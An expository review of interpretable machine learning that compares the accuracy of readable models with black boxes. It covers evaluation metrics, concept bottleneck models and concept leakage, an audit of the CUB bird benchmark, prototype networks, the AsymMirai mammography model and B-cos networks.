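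Statisticians call these measures strictly proper, meaning that a model gets the best expected result only by reporting the true probabilities. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* notes that the AUC and the area under the precision-recall curve are not strictly proper, because they depend only on the order of the scores.

But neither measure tests only calibration. A model that predicts a 10% risk for every patient is perfectly calibrated in the example, but its Brier score is 0.09, worse than either version of the rule, because it doesn't separate ill patients from healthy ones. A plot of predicted against observed risk shows calibration directly.

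Calibration matters particularly for readable models, because their users may trust the predicted probabilities without checking them. A GAM's curves show exactly how the model calculated a 31% risk of death, but not whether 31% of similar patients die.

### Training for the measure itself

Most classifiers learn by minimising log loss or something similar, even if researchers then compare them by F1 or AUC. Training directly for F1 or AUC is difficult because both depend on counts, and a tiny change to a network's weights usually leaves those counts unchanged. The gradient is therefore usually zero and can't be used to adjust the weights.

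Tsoi and colleagues got around this for F1 by replacing the sharp jump at the threshold with a sloping line. A case just above the threshold then counts as partly positive, so any small change in its score affects F1. On the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict who has a high income, this raised a network's F1 from 0.26 to 0.63 and lowered its accuracy from 0.80 to 0.78.

But each of these F1 scores is an average over nine thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. An ordinary network with one well-chosen threshold might have closed much of the gap. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from better ranking. Its AUC figures can't show this either, because the ordinary network's AUC was only 0.58, far below what standard models usually reach on this dataset.

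For AUC, Zhou and Skiena (2023) asked in *Does it pay to optimize AUC?* whether earlier attempts had brought so little because the algorithms only approximated the goal. They wrote an algorithm that finds the linear model with the highest possible AUC on the training data. Since it is practical only with very few features, they compressed 50 real datasets to two or three features each. They compared it with logistic regression that gave the rare class extra weight:

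| Features | Data | Datasets where the AUC-optimal model was significantly better | Datasets where weighted logistic regression was significantly better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Training | 17 | 0 |
| Two | Test | 11 | 2 |
| Three | Training | 4 | 0 |
| Three | Test | 2 | 6 |

Even a perfect optimiser gained little on new cases, and with three features it did slightly worse. Zhou and Skiena attribute this mainly to overfitting, because their algorithm, unlike the logistic regression, didn't penalise large coefficients.

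On the same 50 datasets with all their features, ordinary logistic regression had a significantly higher test AUC than SPAM, an approximate linear method that trains for AUC, on 38 datasets and a lower one on 2. Random forests beat RankBoost, a more complex approximate method that trains for AUC, on 34 and lost on 9. Training for AUC therefore probably would not have changed how readable models and black boxes ranked in this experiment. Training for F1 might change the ranking in other studies, especially if researchers trained only the readable models or only the black boxes for F1 and left the others at a threshold of 0.5.

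### What the benchmarks can tell us

The 90-dataset study found much the same picture with accuracy as with F1, which is some reassurance that a few datasets with rare classes didn't produce the whole result. But the two measures are not independent checks, because both are calculated from the same table of correct and incorrect labels, at the same threshold. The researchers tuned settings such as tree depth and network size, but didn't list thresholds among them. If the black boxes lost some F1 because their thresholds weren't tuned, the study understates their lead. AUC would probably also have increased their lead over the small trees and rule sets, because those models give many cases the same score.

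Billa and colleagues focused on F1 because they found that precision, recall and accuracy were highly correlated with it. They don't list AUC among their measures. They did repeat part of the analysis with the Brier score, which needs no threshold, and again found no stable order among the readable classifiers. This makes it less likely that the lack of a clear winner resulted from the choice of F1. The experiment included no black boxes, so it can't show whether the gap between them and readable classifiers would change with the measure.

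Most evidence based on AUC comes from readable models other than rule lists. Caruana's hospital comparison and TabArena both tested GAMs, which rarely give two cases the same score. Coarse scores therefore probably don't explain the AUC gaps they report, but those gaps may understate the gap for a short rule list.

Zhou and Skiena come closest to a direct test, since they compared logistic regression with black boxes by AUC and also calculated F1 for some of their models. Most of their datasets had at most 10% positives. These are the AUC results on unseen cases:

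| Black box | Black box significantly better | Logistic regression significantly better |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 31 of 50 | 17 of 50 |
| Gradient boosting | 29 of 50 | 19 of 50 |
| Support vector machine with curved boundaries | 26 of 50 | 23 of 50 |

Logistic regression won more often than its reputation suggests. Some of these wins may be tiny, because the researchers repeated each comparison on 200 random splits of the same data, which makes even very small differences statistically significant.

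They also report that logistic regression did well on AUC but not on F1 on the compressed datasets. All the competitors there were linear, so this isn't direct evidence about black boxes. The likely cause is the threshold for predicting a positive. When 10% of cases are positive, the weighted version of logistic regression counts each positive nine times as heavily as each negative. This multiplies the predicted odds by about nine, so its threshold of 0.5 corresponds to about 0.1 in the ordinary version. The two versions rank cases almost equally well, and their AUCs differed significantly on only 13 of the 50 full datasets.

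No study seems to have measured how often switching from F1 to AUC changes whether a readable model or a black box wins. The worked example proves only that the winner can change. Reversals are most likely where the gap between the models is small, positives are rare and nobody has tuned the threshold. Small gaps, at least, are common on tabular data.

### What a fair comparison should report

People who know how they will use a model can weigh its errors by the harm they do. Suppose a missed patient is five times as bad as a false alarm. If the predicted probabilities are calibrated, the hospital should flag everyone whose risk is above 1/6. The rule and the black box then each flag 12 patients, with 4 false alarms and 2 missed patients. The total harm is 4 + 2 × 5 = 14 for both, so choosing the interpretable rule does no extra harm.

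Now suppose that in a second hospital a false alarm is five times as bad as a missed patient, perhaps because the treatment is dangerous. The threshold rises to 5/6. The rule's highest score is 0.667, so it flags nobody and misses all 10 patients, for a total harm of 10. If the black box scores its first four patients above 5/6, it flags them and misses six, for a harm of 6. The rule is clearly worse than the black box here, although it was as good in the first hospital.

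A benchmark can't anticipate every use, but it can give readers enough to work out the comparison for their own. It should report:

- the four counts of correct and incorrect labels for every model, with thresholds chosen by the same method on cases outside the test set
- the share of positives, which class counts as positive, and whether any F1 score is a macro average
- the AUC and the number of distinct scores each model produces, plus the precision-recall area if users will act only on the highest scores
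- the Brier score or log loss, and a calibration plot if people will read the scores as probabilities
- how much each gap varies between test samples

The last item matters most when positives are rare. With only ten ill patients, the rule's F1 would have fallen from 0.727 to 0.667 if it had missed one more.

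## What does it cost to make a network decide through named concepts?

The GAMs, trees and rule lists in these benchmarks need meaningful input features, which a photograph's pixels don't provide. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) creates such features by first scoring named concepts, such as "black wings", and then predicts the label from those scores alone. Researchers had built early versions by 2009, but ordinary networks soon outperformed them, which helped create the belief that interpretability reduces accuracy on images.

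### The original concept bottleneck

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived the idea with a simple recipe for converting an ordinary network. The developer resizes one layer so that it has one unit per concept, and adds a loss that grows as each unit's output gets further from the concept's true value. The training images need concept labels as well as class labels, but new images don't. There are three ways to train the two parts:

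- **Independent:** the second part learns from the true concept labels, separately from the first.
- **Sequential:** the first part learns to predict the concepts, then the second part learns from those predictions.
- **Joint:** both parts learn together, minimising the label loss plus a weight λ times the concept loss. With λ at zero, this is an ordinary network.

Koh and colleagues tried all three on two tasks. The first was identifying bird species in CUB, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 species, using 112 yes/no concepts for colours, shapes and patterns. The second was grading arthritis from 0 to 3 on knee X-rays, using ten concepts such as bone spurs.

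| Model | Bird species wrong | Typical error in knee grade |
|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM | 24.0% | 0.435 |
| Sequential CBM | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Joint CBM | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 0.441 |
| Network that also predicts the concepts but needn't use them | 16.2% | 0.425 |

The best black box was 3.7 percentage points more accurate than the best concept bottleneck model (CBM) at classifying birds. The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on X-rays. Radiologists use the model's ten X-ray concepts to decide the grade, so the list leaves out little that matters.

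A good list can even improve accuracy, because the second part has far fewer inputs to learn from. Koh and colleagues worked this out for a simple case in which every relationship is linear and the concepts contain everything the image reveals about the target. With d inputs, k concepts, and noise of variance σ_C² in the concepts and σ_Y² in the target, the independent CBM's avoidable error, as a share of the ordinary model's, is in the limit of many training cases at most

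(k/d × σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

With 100 inputs, 10 concepts and a target four times as noisy as the concepts, the bound is (0.4 + 1) / 5 = 0.28, so the CBM has at most 28% of the ordinary model's avoidable error.

People can also correct a CBM. If it reports a bone spur where a radiologist sees only a flaw in the image, she can change that score and the second part will recalculate the grade. When Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing two predicted concepts per X-ray with their true values, the typical error fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3. On birds, the joint CBM was the most accurate without corrections but improved less with them than the independent CBM did. On X-rays, a joint CBM with too small a λ made slightly more errors after correction, because its concept scores didn't match the concepts well.

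The bottleneck also helped when the backgrounds of the bird photographs changed. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own type of background for training and swapped the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misidentified the species in 62.7% of test photographs, and the joint CBM in 48.2%. Many species share each concept, so the same concept appears against many backgrounds in training, which makes the background a poor clue to it.

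### Incomplete concepts and side channels

Suppose a list of concepts includes a bird's colour and beak but not its size. A crow and a raven then match on every concept. If the two species are equally common, a model that uses only the true concepts will get half of these birds wrong, however much data it has. A black box can use their size. The incomplete list adds what learning theorists call approximation error.

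A list of concepts C is complete if, once the concepts are known, the image X adds no information about the label Y, or I(Y; X | C) = 0. Real lists rarely meet this condition, because someone has to think of every useful concept in advance and then label thousands of images. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) reports that an independent CBM trained on only 22 of the CUB concepts identified 47.6% of the birds.

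One remedy is a side channel, which passes extra unnamed information from the image to the label. A hybrid CBM, for example, adds unnamed units beside the concept units. This can restore accuracy, but Koh and colleagues had already pointed out that if a user corrects "long beak", the prediction may not change as it should, because the side channel may also carry information about the beak.

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, tried to avoid this by attaching the extra information to the concepts. For each concept, a concept embedding model (CEM) computes two lists of numbers from the image, v⁺ for when the concept is present and v⁻ for when it is absent. It also computes a probability p that the concept is present, and mixes the two lists:

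concept vector = p × v⁺ + (1 − p) × v⁻

A linear layer predicts the label from all the concept vectors together. If the model gives "black wings" a probability p of 0.1 and a user knows the wings are black, the user can set p to 1, which changes the concept's vector to v⁺. During training, the algorithm makes such corrections at random so that the label layer learns to respond to them. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report that CEMs were about as accurate as ordinary networks or better, and that corrections helped them more than they helped ordinary CBMs.

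But a user sees only the probabilities, while the label depends on the vectors. The network computes v⁺ separately for each image, so the vector for "black wings" can differ between a crow and a raven even if p is 1 for both. A user therefore could not work out the prediction from the concepts on the screen.

This is an example of concept leakage, in which concept scores or vectors carry information about the label beyond what the named concepts mean. Ordinary CBMs can leak too. A network might score "black wings" at 0.95 for crows and 0.85 for ravens. Both scores mean "yes" to a reader, but the label layer can use the difference to tell the species apart. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) uses a leakage score that is higher when predicted concepts reveal more about the label than the true concepts would. A CEM scored 0.098 and a CBM 0.052. A third design scored almost zero, but only because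 it predicts the label from the image without using its concepts, so a low leakage score doesn't prove that a model relies on its concepts.

### An audit of the bird benchmark

The usual evidence that concept models lose little accuracy is their performance on CUB. Doubts about this evidence go back at least to *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), which mapped the pixels that influenced each concept score and found examples where a concept such as wing pattern depended on the whole bird. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) examined the benchmark much more thoroughly in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*.

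In the original data, one crowd worker marked which concepts were present in each photograph. Koh and colleagues considered these labels too noisy and replaced them with a majority vote for each species, so if most photographs of crows were marked as having black wings, all of them got that label. A model can therefore predict every concept label correctly just by recognising the species, even if the wings are hidden.

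The species labels and the original image labels agree on only about 82% of image-concept pairs, so a model that predicted exactly what the worker saw would have a concept accuracy of about 82%. The CBM and CEM in the audit reached about 95%, which Saralajew and colleagues say is possible only if a model infers unseen concepts from the species.

Next, they trained simple classifiers to predict the species from the true image labels, without the photograph. The best got 37.5% right, compared with 0.5% for guessing and often more than 70% for published concept models.

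Accuracy from named concepts could be higher than 37.5%. Some of the workers' labels are wrong, and a yes/no label for "brown wings" omits the exact shade, which a network could legitimately use. The dataset also has fewer than 60 photographs per species, including those for testing, so a classifier may not learn all it could from the labels. Still, the gap between 37.5% and more than 70% is large enough to ask where the additional accuracy comes from.

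#### Information outside the concept scores

Saralajew and colleagues first checked whether they could recover each model's predictions from its concept scores. They froze each trained model and fitted a new linear classifier to its scores alone.

| Model | Concept labels used in training | Model's own accuracy | Accuracy from concept scores alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | One list per species | 72.6% | 69.0% |
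| CEM | One list per species | 76.9% | 69.7% |
| CBM | Separate for each image | 58.2% | 57.2% |
| CEM | Separate for each image | 67.5% | 52.2% |

With one list per species, the CEM was 4.3 points more accurate than the CBM, but its scores were only 0.7 points more informative. With separate labels for each image, the CEM was 9.3 points more accurate, but its scores were less informative than the CBM's. When the new classifier used the CEM's internal vectors instead of its scores, it recovered most or all of the missing accuracy. Nearly all of the CEM's advantage therefore came from information that users don't see.

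#### Information inside the concept scores

The scores also predicted the species far better than the true image labels did. To find out why, Saralajew and colleagues built models that could use only their concept scores, and varied how much of the photograph could influence each local feature. In an ordinary ResNet50 network, each feature draws on most or all of the image, while BagNet, a related network, confines each feature to a small square patch.

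| Area behind each feature | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from concept scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

With 33-pixel patches, the scores carried about as much information about the species as the true image labels. This suggests that most of the extra accuracy came from using evidence outside the part of the bird that the concept describes. But not all of the 29-point drop comes from losing that outside evidence. A small patch may also cut off the shape of a wing, which is legitimate evidence, and BagNet may differ from ResNet50 in other ways. The drop is therefore a rough guide to where the accuracy came from, not an exact measure of how much is lost when each concept is limited to the part it describes.

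Joint training was another source of species information. Adding the label loss to the 33-pixel model raised species accuracy from 43% to 55% but cut concept accuracy from 90% to 71%. The overall strength of the network's features also mattered, because stronger features raise many concept scores at once. When Saralajew and colleagues removed this effect from a standard CBM, its species accuracy fell from 39.8% to 3.4%.

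#### Looking at the wrong part of the bird

Even small patches didn't ensure that a score for "striped wing" came from the wing. When all images of a species shared one list of concepts, the strongest response was near the correct part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. The head is the best clue to the species, and therefore to every concept on that species' list. When each image had its own labels, the figures were 59% and 46%.

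Finally, Saralajew and colleagues blurred the part of the bird that each concept describes. The CEM's score for the concept fell by an average of only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, and blurring a random area lowered it by half as much. Yet blurring the relevant part changed the predicted species in 19% of cases, and someone watching the concept scores would have had little idea why. In the 33-pixel model, blurring the relevant part lowered the score by 0.437 on a scale from −1 to 1, far more than blurring a random area did.

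The audit covers one dataset and didn't test corrections by users. But it greatly weakens CUB as evidence that using concepts doesn't reduce accuracy. A model can score over 70% on CUB, with concept accuracy near 95%, while relying heavily on information outside its named concepts.

### The case for some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga, who led the work on CEMs, argues in the 2026 paper that researchers are wrong to treat all leakage as a defect. If the list of concepts is incomplete, a model without leakage has to be inaccurate, and few people will use it. He calls leakage "benign" if the extra information covers what the concepts leave out, and the information about each concept stays in the part of the model that a user changes when correcting that concept.

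To encourage this, he adds a third loss during training. The algorithm sets every concept to its true value, as if a user had corrected them all, and penalises any remaining errors in the label. This pushes the label layer to use the corrected concepts and the unnamed units to supply only what the concepts lack.

He tested this on the 22-concept version of CUB with a hybrid that had 500 unnamed units. It identified 73.3% of the birds, against 47.6% for the CBM without leakage. Its concept scores were almost as good, with an average AUC of 0.937 against 0.939, and its accuracy rose as he corrected more concepts. He also compared the five inputs with the largest weights for each species in the two models. On average, the models shared 4.3 of the five, about as many as two CBMs that differed only in their random starting weights. Without the third loss, they shared only 2.0.

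Leakage therefore doesn't have to make corrections useless, and this hybrid is clearly a better tool than the CBM for someone who wants accurate predictions and a way to correct them. But it may be less interpretable, because five large weights may count for less than 500 small ones combined. The difference in accuracy means the hybrid was right and the CBM wrong on at least a quarter of the photographs, and a reader can't explain those successes by the named concepts alone.

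Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a strict CBM with the same 22 concepts can't explain the species more fully. This is true, but the strict CBM's explanation covers everything its label layer uses. In a hospital, the 500 unnamed units could encode a misleading pattern, like the one that linked asthma to low risk, and no doctor would find it. He accepts that such shortcuts are a legitimate worry, but regards them as a problem of neural networks in general.

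Saralajew and colleagues agree that some leakage can be benign. They ask only that researchers find out where the extra accuracy comes from before crediting it to the concepts.

### Random words as concepts

Labelling concepts by hand is expensive, so many recent CBMs use other AI models to do it. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023), a language model lists concepts based on the class names. A vision-language model such as CLIP then scores how well each concept matches each training image. The image network stays frozen, and the developer uses these scores to train a concept layer on top of it, then trains a final layer to predict the class.

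Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out a basic flaw in this design. Both layers are linear, and two linear layers in a row are equivalent to one. Suppose the frozen network produces two features, x₁ and x₂, and the concept layer computes

striped = 2x₁ + x₂

furry = x₁ − x₂

If the score for "tiger" is 3 × striped + furry, it equals 7x₁ + 2x₂. Now replace the concepts with two meaningless strings:

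yeoxs = x₁ + x₂

mdacdbud = x₁

The label layer can use 2 × yeoxs + 5 × mdacdbud, which again equals 7x₁ + 2x₂. The predictions are identical, so the accuracy can't depend on what the concepts mean.

This happened on ImageNet100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, where linear CBMs were over 85% accurate with random strings as concepts, and also with terms from Roman law. The flaw may also explain an older result that looked reassuring. When the developers of the label-free CBM had the language model write a new list of concepts, accuracy on the full ImageNet dataset fell only from 71.95% to 71.89%, although the explanations for individual images could change considerably.

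The trick works only if there are enough concepts to preserve the features. In *Enhancing Interpretable Image Classification Through LLM Agents and Conditional Concept Bottleneck Models*, Jiang, Mehta and colleagues (2025) likewise found that 512 random words gave strong accuracy with a version of CLIP that describes each image with exactly 512 numbers. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) prove that fewer can suffice. If the features of real images vary in only 100 independent directions, 100 random concepts are typically enough to reconstruct them exactly. On the CIFAR-100 image benchmark, CBMs with meaningful concepts were only marginally more accurate than CBMs with the same number of random ones.

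#### Two remedies and what they achieve

Tapli and colleagues offer two remedies in their CBM-Suite package. The first splits the concept layer into two layers with a non-linear function between them, so that the concept and label layers no longer collapse into one. With this change, replacing relevant concepts with random strings lowered accuracy on ImageNet100 by about 25 points.

That is real progress, but the model with random strings still scores roughly 60%, compared with 1% for guessing among 100 classes. Much of the accuracy still doesn't depend on the meaning of the concepts.

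The second remedy, distillation, addresses the accuracy lost to the bottleneck. Tapli and colleagues first train a linear classifier on the image features, with no concepts in between. They then train the CBM's label layer to match both this classifier's output and the true labels.

| Dataset | CBM | CBM with distillation | Teacher without concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet100 | 82.3% | 85.5% | 91.3% |
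| Places365 (photographs of scenes) | 33.6% | 35.4% | 47.3% |

Distillation closed about a third of the gap on ImageNet100 and an eighth on Places365. It changes only the label layer, so it can't put new information into the concept scores, but it may help that layer use information that already leaks through them. Tapli and colleagues say this needs further study.

The gap also depends heavily on the components. With a stronger image network and a different vision-language model, the CBM reached 96.1% on ImageNet100 and the linear classifier 96.6%. That half-point gap would be negligible for most purposes, but the random-string test used the weaker components, so it doesn't show how much of the 96.1% depends on the concepts.

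#### Other tests of meaning

Schmalwasser and colleagues built a more demanding test from artificial images of shapes that vary in colour and texture. They knew which concepts defined each of the 36 classes, so they could replace the trained label layer with the correct rule. If each concept score measures the concept it is named after, accuracy should stay high.

All the tested models were at least 99% accurate with their own label layers. With the correct rule instead, one that had learned its concepts from very different-looking images fell to 21%. VLG-CBM, which takes its concept labels from an object detector, fell to 4%, barely above guessing. The detector had learned from natural photographs, so plain shapes may have been unusually hard for it. A model trained on true concept labels with a quarter of them randomly flipped still scored 98%. Random labeling errors average out, but when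 a detector makes the same mistake every time, the network learns a different concept.

Another weakness of VLG-CBM is that during training it looks in each image only for the concepts listed for that image's class, so finding any of them reveals the class. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) replaces VLG-CBM's concepts with phrases such as "bird pizza" and gives examples in which one or two of these phrases are enough for a correct prediction.

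Making explanations more truthful may reduce accuracy only slightly. Jiang and colleagues' model was on average 3.45 points less accurate than a linear classifier without concepts. It uses a language model to identify concepts that can't apply to a class and stops them from counting in that class's favour. Removing this restriction raised accuracy by 2.3 points on CIFAR-100, 0.3 on pets and 0.1 on flowers, but roughly halved a score for how true and distinctive the explanations were. But GPT-4o identified the impossible concepts and the closely related GPT-4-turbo graded the explanations, so the two may make the same mistakes.

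### AnyBottle and the case for no cost

The best recent evidence that concepts needn't reduce accuracy comes from *ANYBOTTLE* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026). Its method searches a frozen image network for useful patterns and names them only at the end, rather than starting with a list of words.

The patterns come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's internal activity as a combination of a few patterns from a dictionary of thousands. A black-box teacher, a small neural network trained on the same image features, then guides the selection:

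1. Find the images on which the current model's output differs most from the teacher's.
2. Find the regions of those images that influence the teacher but not the current model.
3. List the patterns that are active in those regions, and add the one that best accounts for the remaining difference.
4. Retrain the model and repeat until it is close enough to the teacher or stops improving.

On a set of ten easy classes, the algorithm added a pattern for toothed chains in the eleventh round, which helped the model recognise chainsaws, and one for small spheres in the fifteenth, which helped it recognise golf balls. In the last stage of training, the algorithm repeatedly hides all but the first few concepts so that the finished model can stop early on easy images. The model needed two concepts to recognise a gorilla in one image with over 90% confidence, but 14 to reach 95% for a polar bear.

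Across six image datasets, AnyBottle was on average 0.4 percentage points less accurate than its teachers. It was more accurate than its teacher on 102 kinds of flower, and within two points on dog breeds and skin lesions. The text results were similar. With about 94 concepts, it sorted news articles by topic with 90.4% accuracy, 0.2 points below its teacher.

These figures compare AnyBottle with a teacher that uses the same frozen features, not with the best black box for each task. This matters most for skin lesions, where the teacher was weak. If a network trained specifically on skin lesions did much better, interpretability would reduce accuracy there by more than the comparison suggests. The models also use 145 concepts on average, far above the limit of seven in the study of 90 tabular datasets, although a single prediction may need only a few.

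High accuracy is again poor evidence that the concepts are meaningful. When Stammer and colleagues replaced their scoring rule with random selection from the dictionary, the model's accuracy was still within 2.1 points of the teacher's, though it needed 231 concepts. The scoring rule mainly made the set smaller and more coherent. They measured coherence by how closely the image regions that most strongly activate a concept resemble one another, and the score was 0.36 with the full method and 0.27 with random selection.

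Even when a concept's examples look coherent, the concept may not respond to what a person would notice in them. AnyBottle takes each concept's score from the image patch where the pattern is strongest, but in image networks of this type, every patch can contain information from the whole picture, so the problem with the bird models could recur. Stammer and colleagues leave it to future work to check that the evidence for each concept is correct. They also note that AnyBottle will copy any misleading shortcut the teacher relies on, although a person may spot it more easily among a hundred concepts than among thousands.

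The concept names are the least tested part. An AI agent proposes them after training by generating or editing images and recording how a concept responds. Accuracy would therefore be the same if every name were wrong. A better test is whether someone who knows only the name can predict when the concept will be active.

Stammer and colleagues ran a version of this test on text. One language model described each concept from the documents that activated it most, and another used the description to predict how strongly new documents would activate the concept. For the two models with trained teachers, the correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.47 on news and 0.53 on medical abstracts, so the descriptions accounted for only about a quarter of the variation. They say nobody has yet verified the agent's names for image concepts.

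## What do other interpretable network designs cost?

A concept bottleneck restricts one layer of a network to named concepts. Other designs restrict the last step, the arithmetic inside each layer or the number of connections. Some of these designs lose less than a percentage point of accuracy in published comparisons, but one needs at least a hundred times as much computation as an ordinary network. Several of the comparisons gave one side an advantage.

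### Matching an image to stored examples

ProtoPNet, which Rudin's group published in 2019, is the bird classifier she cites when she argues that a network can be interpretable without losing accuracy. It begins with an ordinary image network that lacks its final layer. As *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) explains, this part turns a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels into a 7 × 7 grid, with a list of numbers for each cell. ProtoPNet then takes three steps:

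1. It compares every cell with a set of prototypes, which are lists of numbers that each represent part of a training image, such as a crow's beak.
2. It keeps each prototype's highest similarity to any cell.
3. It adds up these similarities, using a weight for each prototype and species, to get a score for every species.

A user can look up which prototypes contributed most to a score, and a heat map shows where in the photograph each one matched.

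*This looks like what?* (2025), a review of such models, divides the training into three stages. First, the algorithm adjusts the image network and the prototypes while the final layer stays fixed. Next, it replaces each prototype with a patch from a real training image, so that users can look at it. This changes the similarities, so the last stage refits the final layer. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) describes two extra losses that shape the prototypes. One keeps some part of every image close to a prototype, and the other keeps images away from the prototypes of other species. Unlike the original concept bottleneck, the model needs no labels for wings or beaks.

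The fairest baseline is the same image network with an ordinary final layer. *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (2022) lists five such baselines on the CUB bird photographs, with accuracies from 75.1% to 82.3%. A prototype network with 78% accuracy would be 2.9 points above the weakest baseline and 4.3 points below the strongest.

How the photographs are prepared can matter as much. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) lists accuracies of both 80.6% and 86.1% for ST-ProtoPNet, a later model, on the same type of image network. The two figures probably differ because ST-ProtoPNet's developers cropped the photographs to the bird in only one case.

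The same paper found that in ProtoPNet's original code, accuracy on the test set influenced the training. This may have inflated ProtoPNet's results and made any gap look smaller than it was. The paper's own model, PixPNet, was tuned on separate validation data and still outperformed ProtoPNet and several of its successors. PixPNet also used a shallower network, in which each cell draws on a smaller area of the photograph, so a match on the beak is more likely to depend on the beak.

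Among prototype networks, the more interpretable models may even be more accurate. The 2022 benchmark found that the more accurate models generally had prototypes that matched the same body part more consistently. A model that compares one bird's head with another bird's stomach is hard to interpret and also likely to get the species wrong. But the benchmark found only a correlation across published models, which doesn't prove that making prototypes more consistent would raise accuracy.

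Whole training examples can also serve as an explanation. Bolević, Brajović and colleagues (2026) tried this in *GraphNNK* on NCI1, a set of chemical compounds represented as graphs. They trained an ordinary graph network, which turns each compound into a list of numbers, then replaced its final layer. For each new compound, the replacement finds the 50 training compounds with the most similar lists. It then chooses non-negative weights that bring the weighted sum of those lists as close as possible to the new compound's list.

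Most of the weights are zero. For example, if three compounds have nonzero weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, dividing each by the total gives 0.5, 0.375 and 0.125. If the first two compounds are positive and the third is negative, the predicted probability of a positive is 0.5 + 0.375 = 0.875.

The replacement was more accurate than the ordinary layer with the version of the network that did best on validation data. At epoch 90, for example, it scored 82.7% against 77.9%. It generally did worse with the last version saved during training, but the first result matters more because developers would normally use the version that did best on validation data. However, these results come from a single dataset, and Bolević and colleagues report only one group of settings for the network, so better tuning might have helped the ordinary layer catch up. The explanation is also partial, because a chemist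 can see which known compounds determined the prediction but not why the network treats them as similar.

### Comparing the left breast with the right

Rudin's group has also published a medical model that performs measurably worse than its black-box counterpart, Mirai. Mirai uses four mammograms to predict a woman's risk of breast cancer over the next one to five years. An image network processes each mammogram, and a transformer combines the results.

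*AsymMirai* (Donnelly, Moffett et al., 2024) tested Mirai on examinations in which one breast was a mirror image of the other. Mirai consistently predicted a low risk, even when the images contained lesions that needed attention. This showed that Mirai relies on differences between the two breasts.

AsymMirai keeps Mirai's image network but replaces the transformer with a simple comparison. It measures how much the image network's output differs between the left and right breast at each location. It finds the area with the largest difference in each of two views, then averages the two values. A red box marks each of these areas for the radiologist.

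| Prediction period | Patients | AsymMirai's AUC | Mirai's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 16,314 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| 2 years | 10,523 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| 3 years | 8,408 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| 4 years | 6,807 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| 5 years | 5,419 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

The difference in performance between the two models was significant for every period when tested directly. Donnelly and colleagues call the performance similar and point out that the confidence intervals overlap, but a direct test is more precise than comparing two separate intervals because both models scored the same patients.

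The true loss in accuracy may be larger, because AsymMirai was trained on patients from the same hospital dataset as the test patients, while Mirai's training data came from elsewhere. Mirai might have a bigger lead if it were retrained on the same data as AsymMirai.

The loss was also larger for African American patients than for white patients. For one-year predictions, AsymMirai's AUC was 0.73 for African American patients, against 0.82 for Mirai. For white patients, it was 0.84, against 0.89 for Mirai. Only 3.75% of the data used to train Mirai's image network, which AsymMirai also uses, came from African American patients.

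In return, a radiologist can sometimes recognise a bad prediction. AsymMirai rated one 73-year-old woman as high-risk because of a badly positioned mammogram, and the red box revealed the problem. Mirai also gave her a high score, in the 84th percentile, but didn't show where the score came from. Radiologists might do better with AsymMirai than with Mirai if they often caught such mistakes, but the study didn't test this.

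Donnelly and colleagues also report a three-year AUC of 0.92 for 183 patients whose red box stayed in nearly the same place between examinations. That figure can't be compared with Mirai's 0.72 because Mirai's figure covers all patients.

### One linear map per image

ProtoPNet and AsymMirai leave most of the network opaque. B-cos networks change the arithmetic in every layer instead. An ordinary neuron's weighted sum of its inputs x, with weights w, equals ‖w‖ × ‖x‖ × cos(x, w). Here ‖x‖ is the length of the input vector, and the cosine is 1 if the inputs and weights point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, set the length of the weights to 1 and raise the size of the cosine to a power B:

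B-cos(x; w) = ‖x‖ × |cos(x, w)|^B × sign of cos(x, w)

Suppose the input has length 10, and its cosine is 0.9 with one neuron's weights and 0.3 with another's. The outputs are 9 and 3 with B = 1, and 8.1 and 0.9 with B = 2, so raising B reduces the poorly matching neuron's output from a third of the better one's to a ninth. A neuron can reach its maximum output only if its weights match the input, so training pushes the weights to resemble the patterns that distinguish the classes.

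The same output can be written as |cos(x, w)|^(B−1) times an ordinary weighted sum. For any one image, the first factor is just a number, so each layer multiplies its input by a matrix. Multiplying the matrices of all the layers together gives a single matrix:

output = W(x) x

The row of W(x) for "crow" contains a weight for every input value, and the crow score is exactly the sum of each value multiplied by its weight. If an image had only two values, 0.8 and 0.4, with weights of 3 and −1, they would contribute 2.4 and −0.4, and the crow score would be 2.0.

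Many ordinary networks also have such a map for each image, but they add constants, called biases, that the map leaves out. *B-cos GNNs* (2026), which extends the design to graphs, notes that an ordinary network's weights for a given input also don't generally match the input in this way.

A B-cos network's explanation of each prediction is therefore exact, whereas LIME and SHAP can't guarantee faithful explanations. But W(x) changes with every image, and a person can't work out by hand how the network arrived at it.

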